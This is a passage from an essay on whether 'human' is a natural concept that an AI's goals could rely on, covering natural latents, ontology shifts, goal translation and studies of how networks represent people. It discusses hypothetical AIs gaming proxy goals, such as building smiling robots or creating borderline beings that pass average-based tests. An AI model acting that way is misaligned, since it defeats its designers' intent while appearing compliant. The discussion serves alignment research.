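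"Person" is a stronger rival to "human" because it covers nearly the same beings for different reasons. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke argued that a creature with a human shape would still be a man even if it had no more reason than a parrot, and that people would call a parrot that could reason and philosophize "a very intelligent rational parrot". He defined a person as a thinking being that has reason and reflection and can consider itself as itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke on Personal Identity* reads the parrot passage as a sign that he was open to persons who are not human. A newborn baby, meanwhile, is human but doesn't obviously meet his definition.

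"Person" may also be natural over different observables, such as what someone says on Monday and what they say on Friday. Once you know their memories, plans and character, Monday's conversation adds little to your prediction of Friday's. A learner that only exchanged messages with people could predict them fairly well with a concept like this and might give little attention to bodies.

"Agent" is broader still, since it could include animals, companies and some software. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something is an agent depends on four choices: where to draw its boundary, which variables to use in deciding whether it causes its own actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behavior count as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be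 a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. It proposes that genuine agency requires the highest of three classes of information processing.

Depending on a frame doesn't rule out "agent" for our purposes, because every natural latent depends on how the learner divides up its observations. But "agent" leaves more room for disagreement than "human" does. Most observers would put the boundary of a person's body at the skin, but they could disagree about whether a company includes its contractors.

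An everyday concept may combine several of these latents. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, concepts such as "car" and "tree" probably need a few latents each, with each natural over different variables. If "human" is like this, it might combine a kind of body, a kind of mind and a line of descent. As long as these occur together, it makes little practical difference which one a learner relies on.

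### When minds and bodies come apart

A small model can show what happens when these traits stop occurring together. Suppose a learner observes ten traits of each being's mind (X1) and ten of its body (X2). Half of all beings are human. Each trait is present in 95 percent of humans and 5 percent of other beings, and the traits are independent within each group.

The label "human" mediates exactly between mind and body, because the model makes the traits independent given the label. It is also very nearly redundant, meaning that either the mind traits or the body traits alone almost determine it. A learner who sees only the ten mind traits is completely unsure of the label when exactly five are present, which happens for about 6 beings in 100,000. If six are present, the odds are 361 to 1 in favor of a human. Averaged over all beings, either set of traits leaves about 0.00009 bits of uncertainty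 about the label. By the theorem of Wentworth and Lorell, any other latent that fully explains the connection between minds and bodies can leave at most about 0.0002 bits of uncertainty about the label.

Suppose the population also includes uploaded minds, which are hypothetical copies of human minds running on computers. They have human mental traits but non-human bodily ones. Say 45 percent of beings are ordinary humans, 45 percent have neither a human mind nor a human body, and 10 percent are uploads. The old label "human" could then come to mean "has a human body", which covers 45 percent of beings, or "has a human mind", which covers 55 percent.

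Each of these still mediates exactly. If you know whether a being's body is human, its mind traits tell you nothing more about its body traits, and the same is true if you know whether its mind is human. But redundancy now fails. Of every 55 beings with human minds, 10 have non-human bodies, so even a learner who is certain that a mind is human can't be sure about the body. The uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with odds of 10 to 45 is 0.684 bits. The question arises for 55 percent of beings, and the average is therefore

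0.55 × 0.684 = 0.376 bits

The figure is the same in the other direction, because 10 of every 55 beings with non-human bodies have human minds. Each label contains only about one bit, so more than a third of its information is missing. If Alice's concept is "human body" and Bob's is "human mind", neither can reliably translate their concept into the other's, even though both concepts fully explain how minds and bodies go together.

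The result depends heavily on how common uploads are. In the table, ordinary humans and other beings divide the rest of the population equally.

| Uploads as a share of all beings | Uncertainty about the body label, given the mind traits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |
| 1% | 0.07 bits |
| 10% | 0.38 bits |

If 0.1 percent of the population are uploads, both labels count as approximately natural, and each translates into the other with an error of about 0.01 bits. But Alice and Bob still disagree about every upload, which would mean a million disagreements in a population of a billion. As with the nearly fair coins, the average error is small only because such cases are rare, so we can't infer from it whether either concept includes uploads.

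People don't always judge categories by averages. Dawkins thought that the discovery of a single surviving *Australopithecus*, an extinct relative of humans, would bring down our system of norms and ethics. One survivor among billions of people would hardly change a statistical measure of how natural "human" is, so the measure wouldn't help a lawyer decide whether the survivor could own property.

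The population that matters to a learner is also the one it observes, which may differ from what exists. Someone who learned about the world mainly from novels would quite often encounter ghosts, talking animals and robots with human personalities. That learner would already have encountered some humanlike minds without human bodies, even though no one has yet uploaded a human mind.

The natural latent also depends on how the traits are divided between the observables. Suppose each observable contained five mind traits and five body traits, instead of ten traits of one kind. With 10 percent uploads, the natural latent would be a three-way label: human, upload or other. This label mediates exactly, and either observable leaves less than 0.014 bits of uncertainty about it. The label determines both "human mind" and "human body", so a learner whose latent explained all the connections between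 these observables would have to distinguish the two concepts. It would represent uploads as a separate group, but the data would not settle whether the word "human" should include them.

### An AI could change which beings exist

A powerful AI could alter the population, which has been treated as fixed so far. *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* imagines genetic engineers creating "panguens", a large group of swimming, waddling, cold-climate animals that are mostly mammals and can all breed with penguins. Penguins would then fit better with the panguens than with the birds, even though penguins hadn't changed. Engineers could similarly weaken the link between humans and other mammals by creating bird-human hybrids, along with a series of lizard hybrids for every other mammal.

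This matters in practice if an AI has the goal of making humans happy. Suppose its designers define humans as featherless bipeds with broad, flat nails, and happiness as smiling with raised levels of certain hormones. These definitions work reasonably well today because almost nothing else meets them, but they are very bad at excluding things that could exist. The AI might find it easier to build tiny robots with painted smiles and some hormones around their processors than to make humans happy.

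A learned concept of "human" should be less likely than a short definition to include non-humans by mistake. A toy robot has no human DNA or parents and can't hold a conversation, so a learner that checked many traits would easily reject it. Beings that match humans on many traits and differ on a few, such as uploaded minds, are harder to classify. If an AI created many of them, it could change which latent was natural. Even if it created only a few, it could exploit the boundary of its concept, which would still pass every test based on averages.

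One precaution would be to test a concept on many possible populations instead of one. *Interoperable High Level Structures* uses a similar condition in its account of properties such as color. It mixes several objects in varying proportions and looks for a latent that stays natural in every mixture. In the mind-and-body model, "human body" would fail such a test because it is nearly natural when uploads make up 0.1 percent of the population and far from natural when they make up 10 percent. But the test would reveal this only if someone had thought to include uploads in the mixture.

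A commenter on *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* suggested relying on descent instead. Penguins are birds because their ancestors were birds, and no later engineering can change that. Another commenter replied that descent gives less protection once an AI is creating new beings. The AI could make microscopic smiley faces whose exact form depended on what humans are like, so they too would have a causal origin in humans. Birds, by contrast, descend from their ancestors through ordinary evolution, with no AI involved. Nearly everything about an upload's mind would come from a particular human, but the upload would have no biological parents, so a rule based on descent would still have to specify whether copying a brain counts.

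## What can new knowledge do to the concept?

An AI's concept of "human" could change even if no new kind of being appeared, because the AI could learn something new about existing people. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) treats carrying goals into a new ontology as a family of problems, some much harder than others. The thesis mainly distinguishes changes in a model's level of detail from changes in context, where the level of detail stays the same but a category has to be reconsidered. For "human", it helps to divide further, into four kinds of refinement.

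### Four kinds of refinement

*Reduction* is the discovery that a thing consists of smaller things. In the 1780s chemists found that water, which most of them had considered an element, is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. The concept of water survived and still applied to what was in rivers. The concept "human" has also survived a reduction. In 1839 the physiologist Theodor Schwann argued that animals, like plants, consist of cells, and nobody had to reconsider who was human. Reduction can even make a concept's boundary easier to check, since a geneticist can now tell from one hair whether it came from a human.

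*Subdivision* is the discovery that one kind is really several. In 1863 the chemist Alexis Damour showed that the stone known as jade was two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Biologists counted the pipistrelle, Britain's most common bat, as one species until the 1990s. Recordings showed that some pipistrelles called at about 45 kilohertz and others at about 55, and DNA then confirmed that the two groups were separate species.

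Dividing humans into groups would threaten the concept "human" only if many other traits followed the same division. Around 1900 Karl Landsteiner discovered that people have different blood groups, but nobody concluded that there were several kinds of human. A person's blood group predicts very little else about them, whereas the pitch of a pipistrelle's call predicts much of its DNA and which other bats it will mate with.

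*Redrawing* moves the boundary of a kind. Carl Linnaeus classed whales as fish in 1735 and as mammals in 1758. New facts were only part of the reason, since Aristotle had already noted that whales and dolphins breathe air and suckle their young. Linnaeus had mostly changed his mind about which traits should count. Other people kept the old boundary for decades, and in 1818 a New York jury decided that whale oil was legally fish oil. The boundary of "human" could move in a similar way. Some biologists class Neanderthals as a separate species and others as a subspecies of *Homo sapiens*, and a learner could switch from one view to the other without changing any of its beliefs about the fossils.

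The fourth kind is the *arrival* of beings that the learner has not had to classify before. They may be new to the world, like the uploaded minds in the mind-and-body example, or new only to the learner. The platypus, which reached British naturalists in the 1790s, had fur and a bill, and later turned out to lay eggs. Zoologists kept the concept "mammal" and gave up the assumption that all mammals bear live young. They could instead have kept the assumption and left the platypus out.

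### Which refinements does the theorem cover?

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem requires two models to make the same predictions about the chosen observables, but not about anything else, so it covers any refinement of a model that leaves those predictions unchanged.

Suppose X1 and X2 are the look and feel of the two ends of a carved stone. Damour's chemistry didn't change what a jeweler should expect of either end. "Jade" was a redundant latent because either end was enough to recognize it. Anyone whose new latent explains how the two ends are related can therefore still work out from it whether the stone is jade, which in the new ontology means "jadeite or nephrite".

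The result is different if the jeweler also weighs the stone. Jadeite is about a tenth denser than nephrite, so even someone who knows that a stone is jade can learn about the density of one end from the density of the other. If the two minerals are equally common and density always distinguishes them, "jade" has a mediation error of one bit. The old concept is still recoverable, but it no longer explains everything the jeweler can measure, and a learner who started with a good set of scales might never form it.

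| Refinement | Precedent | Likely effect on "human" | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Water is a compound | The same people count, and there are new ways to check | Yes, wherever the old predictions still hold |
| Subdivision | Jade is two minerals | The old concept becomes a union of finer ones | Yes for the old observables, but finer concepts may explain the new ones better |
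| Redrawing | Whales become mammals | The old group is recoverable, but the word may move to another group | Only if the predictions stay the same |
| Arrival | The platypus | Some beings fit only part of the concept | Not in general, because a changed population changes the predictions |

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the information in the old concept is still available. A zoologist who classes whales as mammals can still list the animals that people used to call fish. But if an AI's goal is to protect fish, the theorem doesn't determine whether the goal should now use the new meaning of "fish" or still cover the old group, whales included. Subdividing a concept can also cause trouble, since an AI that had to keep up the number of pipistrelles could let one of the two species die out as long as the other grew to replace it.

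### A small change in predictions can change everything

Very few discoveries leave every relevant prediction unchanged. Cell biology, for example, changed what doctors expected of many diseases. The theorem would therefore be more useful if it also guaranteed similar natural latents for agents whose predictions nearly agree. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell show that close predictions do not guarantee similar latents under their usual measure of closeness.

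The counterexample is a channel for sending a message of a million random bits. X1 is the message sent and X2 is the message received. If the channel works, X2 is an exact copy of X1, and the natural latent is the message itself. If the channel is broken, X2 is a million random bits unrelated to X1. There is then no connection to explain, so the natural latent is a constant that contains no information.

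Alice is almost sure that the channel works, but gives a probability of 2^-50, about one in a quadrillion, to its being broken. Bob is almost sure that it is broken, and gives the same tiny probability to its working:

Alice's predictions = (1 − 2^-50) × working + 2^-50 × broken

Bob's predictions = 2^-50 × working + (1 − 2^-50) × broken

Wentworth and Lorell measure the distance between two sets of predictions by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average number of bits of evidence that data from one distribution provide against the other. If the message arrives intact, Alice gave that outcome a probability of about 2^-1,000,000, because every message was equally likely. Bob's probability was about 2^50 times smaller, so the outcome is 50 bits of evidence against his predictions. If unrelated bits come out instead, Bob gave that outcome a probability of about 2^-2,000,000,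 and Alice's was 2^50 times smaller. The divergence is therefore about 50 bits in both directions, which is very little for a system with two million bits.

Each agent also has an almost perfect natural latent, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. Alice's is the message X1, which mediates exactly. It fails redundancy only when the channel is broken and X2 reveals none of the million bits, so its average redundancy error is 2^-50 × 1,000,000, or about a billionth of a bit. Bob's is a constant, which is perfectly redundant because anyone can compute it, and its mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit.

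The mismatch grows with the length of the message. With a billion bits instead of a million, the errors would stay about as small if the divergence rose from 50 bits to 60. No bound proportional to the divergence can account for this.

Bob also needs very little evidence to move from one latent to the other. If he compares input with output one bit at a time, each match doubles the odds that the channel works. After 50 matches the odds are even, and after 70 they are about a million to one in favor. By then Bob has checked 70 bits out of a million, and his natural latent has changed from nothing to the entire message.

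An AI that has learned only a little more than its makers could be in Bob's position. Suppose its makers assume that everyone who writes to it is a person. The label "human" then explains nothing about the messages, because it is the same for all of them. If the AI discovers that half its correspondents are programs, the label starts to matter, because a sender's first message now helps to predict the second. A few dozen strange messages might be enough for the AI to discover this. Good scores on predictive accuracy wouldn't rule out such a change, because the loss that developers minimize in training a language model is a KL divergence plus a constant.

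### Is this a defect?

A commenter on the post, Ruthenis, doubts that natural latents ought to resist small updates. If an experiment decided between two neuroscientific theories of how to predict brain activity, researchers who read the paper would reorganize their whole picture of the brain, and they should. The number of bits they need depends on whether they work through the raw data and replicate the experiment, read the paper, or just trust the abstract, and has little to do with the size of the brain. Ruthenis suggests that KL divergence may be the wrong measure, and that two models should count as close if they recommend similar actions.

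This is a good defense of the mathematics, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has already written a goal using the old concept. The AI may be right to reorganize its model, but its goal will still need something to refer to afterwards.

Other comments question how realistic the example is. Alice and Bob expect opposite things from the same channel, but two learners with slightly different training data would probably not disagree like that. A sensible learner might also avoid using one latent for both possibilities. People with two incompatible theories usually keep both and try to find out which is right. If Alice and Bob did this, they would share the same two ontologies and disagree only about how likely each is to be right. I think this is the most promising reply, though it works only for changes the learner has already thought of.

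### Repairing the latent by resampling

Wentworth and Lorell's partial repair uses a method from *Calculating natural latents via resampling* (2024) that builds a latent directly from an agent's predictions. For each observable, the agent draws a new value from its predicted distribution given all the other observables. Together, the new values form the latent.

For example, suppose you have three batches of 500 rolls of the same biased die. To replace the first batch, you estimate the bias from the other 1,000 rolls, pick a bias at random from the range that fits them, and simulate 500 new rolls. You replace the other two batches the same way. The new rolls preserve the bias, which all three batches shared, but lose anything specific to one batch.

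If three or more observables have a good natural latent, the resampled latent is guaranteed to be reasonably good too. Its redundancy error is at most nine times the good latent's mediation error plus seven times the good latent's redundancy error. In practice, the error can be much lower than this bound. In a test with 24 noisy measurements of one quantity, the resampled latent had a redundancy error of 2.131 bits, compared with 2.139 for the quantity itself. Both errors are large because a single noisy measurement gives limited information about the quantity. The guarantee then implies that no other latent is much better.

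In the channel example, Bob's resampled latent is nearly always noise, with a tiny chance of containing the real input or output, while Alice's nearly always contains the message, with a tiny chance of noise. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they usually reveal, but Alice and Bob now agree, to within about 100 bits, on what any given value of the latent would imply about the channel's input and output.

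Wentworth and Lorell later proved a bound of this sort for any two distributions. They call it mediocre because it grows with the number of observables, and they suggest using only a few observables at a time. The bound can also be too loose for a concept like "human". A gap of 100 bits is small compared with a million-bit message, but a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit, so two agents could stay well within a 100-bit bound and disagree completely about whether a particular being was human.

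The version of the theory for Solomonoff inductors, the idealized learners in the bar example, avoids the tiny-mixtures problem by adding the divergence between the learners' starting assumptions to the error. But 50 extra bits of error would again be far too many for a yes-or-no label.

### Concepts that stay natural when the mixture changes

Another approach is to look for latents that don't depend on how common each possibility is. Suppose an agent's predictions are a weighted average of several distributions, and some latent is approximately natural over the average. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (August 2024) proves that if small changes in the weights don't affect the size of the approximation errors, the latent is also approximately natural over each distribution.

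A reader of the post illustrated the theorem with a trading firm that averages many models of the day's share prices. The firm finds a latent variable, "market factors", that explains why prices move together and that it can estimate from either half of the shares. If this remains true when the firm changes the models' weights in the average, then every model must take market factors into account. The result would not hold if one of the models just output random prices.

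The strength of the guarantee depends on the weight of each distribution:

error in one distribution ≤ error in the mixture ÷ weight of that distribution

This holds because the error in the mixture is at least the weighted average of the separate errors. That is always true for redundancy, but it is true for mediation only if the error stays the same as the weights change.

A distribution with a weight of 10 percent can therefore have at most ten times the error of the mixture. With a weight of 2^-50, the limit is about a quadrillion times the error. In Alice's case, this raises the limit from a billionth of a bit to a million bits, which is exactly how badly her latent fails redundancy if the channel is broken. The theorem is useful only for possibilities to which a learner gives substantial weight. A concept of "human" that works well in a mixture with many uploads should also work for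 uploads alone, but if uploads had a weight of one in a million, the theorem would guarantee almost nothing about them.

### Learning more of the same

Most learning is less dramatic than discovering that a channel works after all. An AI may have more data than its makers, or a slightly different view of the same things. Two posts from 2026 calculate how much these differences matter.

Even a little noise, as with the two rain sensors, leaves nothing informative that two observers can both report with certainty. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* shows that they can still share almost as much information statistically. Two observers who see the same random bit share exactly one bit. If one of them instead sees an unrelated random bit 1 percent of the time, they still share 0.955 bits statistically, but they can no longer both report any of it with certainty. The post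 calls this essentially the tiny-mixtures problem.

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates the smallest possible errors when both observations follow bell curves. If a latent has to explain the whole connection between two nearly identical observations, either one alone will always lack about half a bit of information about the latent that the other would provide. This gap drops to zero only if the observations are exactly the same.

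The half bit also appears with a biased die. If Alice and Bob each have a long run of rolls, equal in length, adding Bob's run to hers would double her data and halve the variance of her estimate. This gives her half a bit of information, however many rolls she had. So an AI with twice its makers' data about a graded quantity, such as how fast people typically age, would have a slightly more precise version of the same concept.

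The effect should be far smaller for a yes-or-no label with a wide gap around it. In the mind-and-body example without uploads, ten traits were already enough to determine the label in nearly every case, and ten more would have added almost nothing. Ordinary learning of this kind is unlikely to make an AI drop "human" as long as the gap remains.

### Translating a goal into the new model

Even if a concept carries over in principle, the AI still has to find it in the new model and attach its goal to it. In 2011, de Blanc proposed a procedure for doing this in models with a finite number of hidden states. In these models, at each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading.

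The procedure looks for two maps, one from new states to old states and one from old to new. Either map can spread a state over several others, so a new state might correspond 70 percent to one old state and 30 percent to another. To test a pair of maps, the agent translates a new state into the old model, uses that model to predict what an action will do, and translates the prediction back. It then compares the result with the new model's direct prediction. It repeats the test for every action, in both directions, and makes a similar comparison for sensor readings. The best pair of maps has the smallest total KL divergence across these comparisons.

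The goal then carries over by averaging. The score of a new state is the average score of the old states it maps to, weighted by how strongly it maps to each:

new score(s) = the sum of φ(t | s) × old score(t), over every old state t

Here φ(t | s) is the share of new state s that maps to old state t. Programmers could in principle run the procedure for many possible ontologies before switching the agent on, so that the agent would never be without a goal.

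In the corridor example, where four cells turned out to be five, a simple search from random starting points got stuck at several different answers, and De Blanc reports the best of ten runs. Translating an old interior cell into the new model and back returned it to itself about 85 percent of the time. De Blanc describes the reverse translation, from the new model to the old and back, as nearly lossless too, but the new middle cell came back as itself only 28 percent of the time and otherwise almost always as one of its two neighbors.

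De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and it doesn't handle continuous models or time steps of different lengths. He suggests studying how people deal with the same problem. Pärnpuu gives the example of a devout Christian who loses her faith but still wants to help the poor, and finds a new basis for that goal in common decency.

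The search for maps also provides no way to conclude that a goal should lapse. Pärnpuu imagines a system whose task is to find the sister of someone who has none. The best-fitting maps might still match "sister" to somebody, because some pair of maps always has the lowest divergence.

The procedure should handle reduction well, because the new model's large-scale behavior stays close to the old one's. It should also handle subdivision, since jadeite and nephrite can both map to "jade". After a redrawing, however, it would tend to preserve the old boundary even if the designers would have been glad to move it. New arrivals, such as uploads, are the hardest case. An upload behaves like a human in some respects but not others, so the best map might divide it between "human" and "not human", as it divided the middle cell of the corridor. If the split were even, the AI would value saving two uploads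 the same as saving one person, only because that ratio made the two models' predictions fit best.

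## Do trained networks form a concept of "human" unprompted, and whom does it cover?

If "human" is a natural abstraction, a network that learns from varied data about our world should develop some representation of people, even if nobody tells it which inputs show people. Some of the earliest evidence comes from a network that learned from unlabeled video.

### Faces and bodies in unlabeled video

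Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with a billion connections on unlabeled frames, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network's only task was to encode each picture using limited internal activity and then reconstruct it from the code.

The researchers then showed the network 37,000 test pictures, 13,026 of them faces, and looked for the unit whose activity best separated faces from everything else. That unit was right 81.7 percent of the time. Always answering "not a face" would have scored 64.8 percent, so the unit made about half as many errors. It also kept responding when a face was larger, off-center or turned to one side. Another unit detected human bodies with 76.7 percent accuracy, and a third detected cat faces with 74.8 percent accuracy.

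The face unit depended on seeing faces in training. When the researchers removed every frame in which a standard program found a face and retrained the network, the best unit scored only 72.5 percent. A fragment of a training picture, used as a template with no learning, could score 74 percent.

A network with a concept of "human" should recognize a person from any of several cues and use that to predict the other cues, so a face detector alone is not enough. Le and colleagues found separate units for faces and bodies but did not test whether the network connected them. Their comparison pictures were also a random mixture, so a unit that responded to people, mannequins and statues alike would probably have scored almost as well as one that responded only to people.

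### A network that has never seen a face

In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed faces more thoroughly. A program and then two people screened about 1.3 million labeled photographs and threw out any that showed the face of a human or another primate, including faces in cartoons and artwork. The researchers trained AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, on 662,619 of the remaining photographs and compared it with a normal AlexNet.

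The face-deprived network still developed two channels (sets of units that detect the same pattern across a picture) that responded more strongly to faces than to any of 204 kinds of object, compared with four in the normal network. Five more deprived networks each developed one or two. The first deprived network's face channels were much less specialized than the normal network's. On average, they responded 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next-best category, compared with 3.63 times in the normal network.

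The researchers then trained a new output stage for the deprived network on labeled examples, including 70 faces. With it, the network recognized 86.5 percent of faces as faces, compared with 93.9 percent for the normal network. It was slightly better at telling 133 individuals apart, with an accuracy of 69.3 percent against 65.9. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how the two networks represented faces. The normal network grouped them tightly together, while the deprived one mixed them in with other objects, which made individual faces easier to separate. The deprived network's face channels also responded about equally to upright and upside-down faces, which suggests that it processed faces like other objects.

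So features learned from other objects are enough to build a rough face detector, but the network didn't treat faces as a distinct category until it had seen some. Some preference for faces may not require any learning, so a face-selective unit is weak evidence of a concept. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports 4,267 face-selective units in networks whose connections were still random. After training on pictures without recognizable faces, there were 2,452, and they were less selective.

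Brains may depend even more on experience. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes monkeys raised for their first year by keepers who wore masks. The monkeys did not develop the brain regions that normally respond to faces, but did develop regions for hands and bodies, which they had seen.

### How researchers find a concept inside a network

A modern network's activity at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers, x. Researchers search x for a concept such as "human" in two main ways.

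The first is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers:

score(x) = w · x + b

A researcher might record the network's activity on a thousand sentences about people and a thousand about objects, then choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high for people and low for objects. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activity contains the information needed to tell people from objects.

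But the network may not use the information the probe finds. The researcher chose the category and supplied the labels, so the probe could succeed even if the network had not formed the concept itself.

The second method, a *sparse autoencoder*, starts without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild x from a large stock of fixed directions, called features:

x ≈ b + f1(x) × d1 + f2(x) × d2 + ...

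Here each d is a feature's direction and each f is how active that feature is. As *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) explains, training favors solutions in which only a few features are active at once. The phrase "human cells", for example, might activate one feature for "human" and another for biology while thousands of others stay at zero. (Le and colleagues' network was also a kind of sparse autoencoder, but it worked on pictures instead of another network's activity.)

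Someone still has to interpret each feature, and the name they give it can mislead. Neuronpedia, a public catalog of features, lists one named "human" in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. According to the catalog, it responds to the word "human" where it describes cells, proteins or studies. That is closer to a feature for an adjective than to a feature for people, which would also respond to "my neighbor" or "the bus driver". A larger autoencoder may also split one feature into several.

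The two methods can give similar results. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* tested how well each could detect whether a language model recognized the people and things named in a text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best single feature scored 0.814 and a probe scored 0.887, but the difference could be due to chance.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a direction by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the network's activity as it runs and seeing whether the output changes. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that sparse-autoencoder features steer language models considerably better than an earlier benchmark had suggested, though not quite as well as telling the model what to write about.

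### People and things in language models

A model trained only on text has no images of faces to learn from, but it needs information about what people can do to predict the next word. After "The bridge was inspected by the", the next word is likely to be something like "engineer", while after "The bridge was flooded by the", it is more likely to be "storm".

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) tested four fairly small language models on thousands of pairs like this. For each sentence, it compared the model's average score for more than 400 words for people, such as "officer" and "farmer", with its average score for more than 400 words for things, substances and events. The models favored the right group in both sentences for 45 to 50 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

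The researchers kept the pairs that each model got right and traced which of its internal connections made the difference. Cutting the 20 most important connections almost eliminated the effect in every model, and cutting other sets of 20 did no comparable damage. This is better evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the models' output depends on these connections.

The mechanism was only partly general, however. Punzo and colleagues also tried sentences from another dataset, with names instead of common nouns as the possible answers. The full models were still right for 84 to 94 percent of pairs, but the connections identified in the first experiment could account for only 5 to 52 percent, so the models must also have used other connections. Because the "animate" words were all words for people, the experiment doesn't show whether the models would group a dog with the farmer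 or with the storm.

### Human or AI?

Chat models also have to represent who is speaking. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of three models playing 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They then subtracted the characters' average activity from the average when the model was acting as its usual assistant, which gave a direction from the other characters toward the assistant.

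Steering a model away from the assistant could make it describe itself as human. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that developed it, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. When they told the steered model to act as a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

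But hermits, actors, ghosts and whales all lie far from the assistant along this direction, so it doesn't simply separate humans from AI. With the same kind of steering, Gemma 2 27B usually invented nonhuman identities, and Llama 3.3 70B invented human and nonhuman ones about equally often.

The assistant character seems to derive partly from human characters. Lu and colleagues also steered *base models*, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. When steered toward the assistant character, the models' completions of "My job is to" more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant.

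Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, looked for a narrower direction, one that controls disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". In three models, Maczan computed this direction by subtracting the average activity without a disclaimer from the average with one. Adding the direction raised the share of answers with a disclaimer by 21 percentage points on average, and subtracting it lowered the share by about 16. A random direction of the same size had little effect in two of the models but lowered the share by 25 points in the third, so the evidence for that model is weaker.

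The format of the conversation also affects how often models give disclaimers. Across eight models, 53 percent of answers to questions about the model itself contained a disclaimer when the input had the usual markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's, compared with 36 percent when it didn't. A chat model's statements about being human or an AI are therefore a poor guide to how it represents either.

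In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), researchers asked a chat model 25 times for a diary entry as itself. Only one entry contained any AI-related vocabulary, and the model typically described a human day. When they asked for the diary of a fictional AI, 12 of the 25 entries contained such vocabulary. The model likely defaulted to a human day because people wrote nearly all the diaries it learned from.

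### Whom does the concept cover?

A network could represent people but treat some of them as more typical than others. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) tests this using *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a word by the contexts in which it appears. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings. On a scale where 1 means identical use, the similarity between "scientist" and "researcher" is 0.767, while the similarity between "scientist" and "smart" is 0.204.

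The embeddings came from 630 billion words of web text. Bailey and colleagues compared 30 words for people in general, such as "person" and "humanity", with 38 words for women and 36 words for men. The general words were closer to the words for men than to the words for women, by a little under half a standard deviation. The gap remained when the researchers removed words such as "he", so it was not just due to writers using those words for people of unknown gender. The words for men also did not appear significantly more often than the words for women.

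The researchers found a related pattern for words that describe character. Words for men were about equally close to traits that people associate with men, such as "outspoken", and traits they associate with women, such as "sympathetic". Words for women were closer to the traits associated with women. The text seems to present women more narrowly than men, who appear as people of any kind.

Race has a similar effect. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* matched each trait to the closest of four groups: White men, White women, Black men and Black women. White men got 59 percent of the traits and Black women got 5 percent, compared with 25 percent each in an even split.

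Models that learn from images show a similar bias. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) studied CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP labeled each face either "a photo of a person" or with a description that named a race or ethnicity. It gave the "person" label to 47.9 percent of White people but to no more than 5 percent of people in any of the other groups, which included Black, East Asian and Indian people. When *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tested CLIP on three sets of faces, the model ranked "person" above "white person" for 51, 54 and 33 percent of the White faces.

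Newer systems also have defaults, but not always the same ones. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave two commercial image generators four neutral descriptions and had each generator make 400 photorealistic pictures per description. Face-analysis software then estimated the gender, race and age of the people in the pictures. The table shows the percentage of people the software classed as men.

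| Description | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The generators' defaults were nearly opposite for gender but almost the same for race. The software classed 96.4 percent of all the generated people as White. Hardly any were children or elderly, and the average estimated age was about 32 for GPT and 27 for Gemini. These defaults can't simply reflect the world's population, which is about half female and mostly not White.

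### Errors at the edge or in the middle?

A network can treat some people as more typical humans than others and still count them all as human, just as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin but both are birds. When CLIP chooses "a photo of a Black person" over "a photo of a person", it still labels the picture as a person. Most of the biases above similarly affect which people a network treats as typical rather than which people it counts as human.

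An AI could correctly recognize every human and still do harm by planning for the typical one. For example, it might design a car seat or choose a dose of medicine to suit a man of about 30, which would protect women, children and elderly people less well.

Some systems do leave people out, though. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) had CLIP choose among 14 labels combining race and gender, three crime-related labels and four nonhuman labels. In one age group, CLIP put 29.5 percent of the photographs into a crime-related or nonhuman category. When the researchers added the label "child", the share fell to 14.7 percent, although CLIP had not changed. Many of the errors evidently came from the choice of labels, so a wrong label does not prove that the network lacks the right concept.

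The same caution applies to tests on people whose appearance is unusual. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) tested two commercial systems on 400 photographs that each showed one person. Amazon's system labeled 399 "person", while ClarifAI's used that label for only 56. But ClarifAI's system also had labels such as "people" and gender-specific labels, so the low count doesn't mean it failed to detect a human in the other 344.

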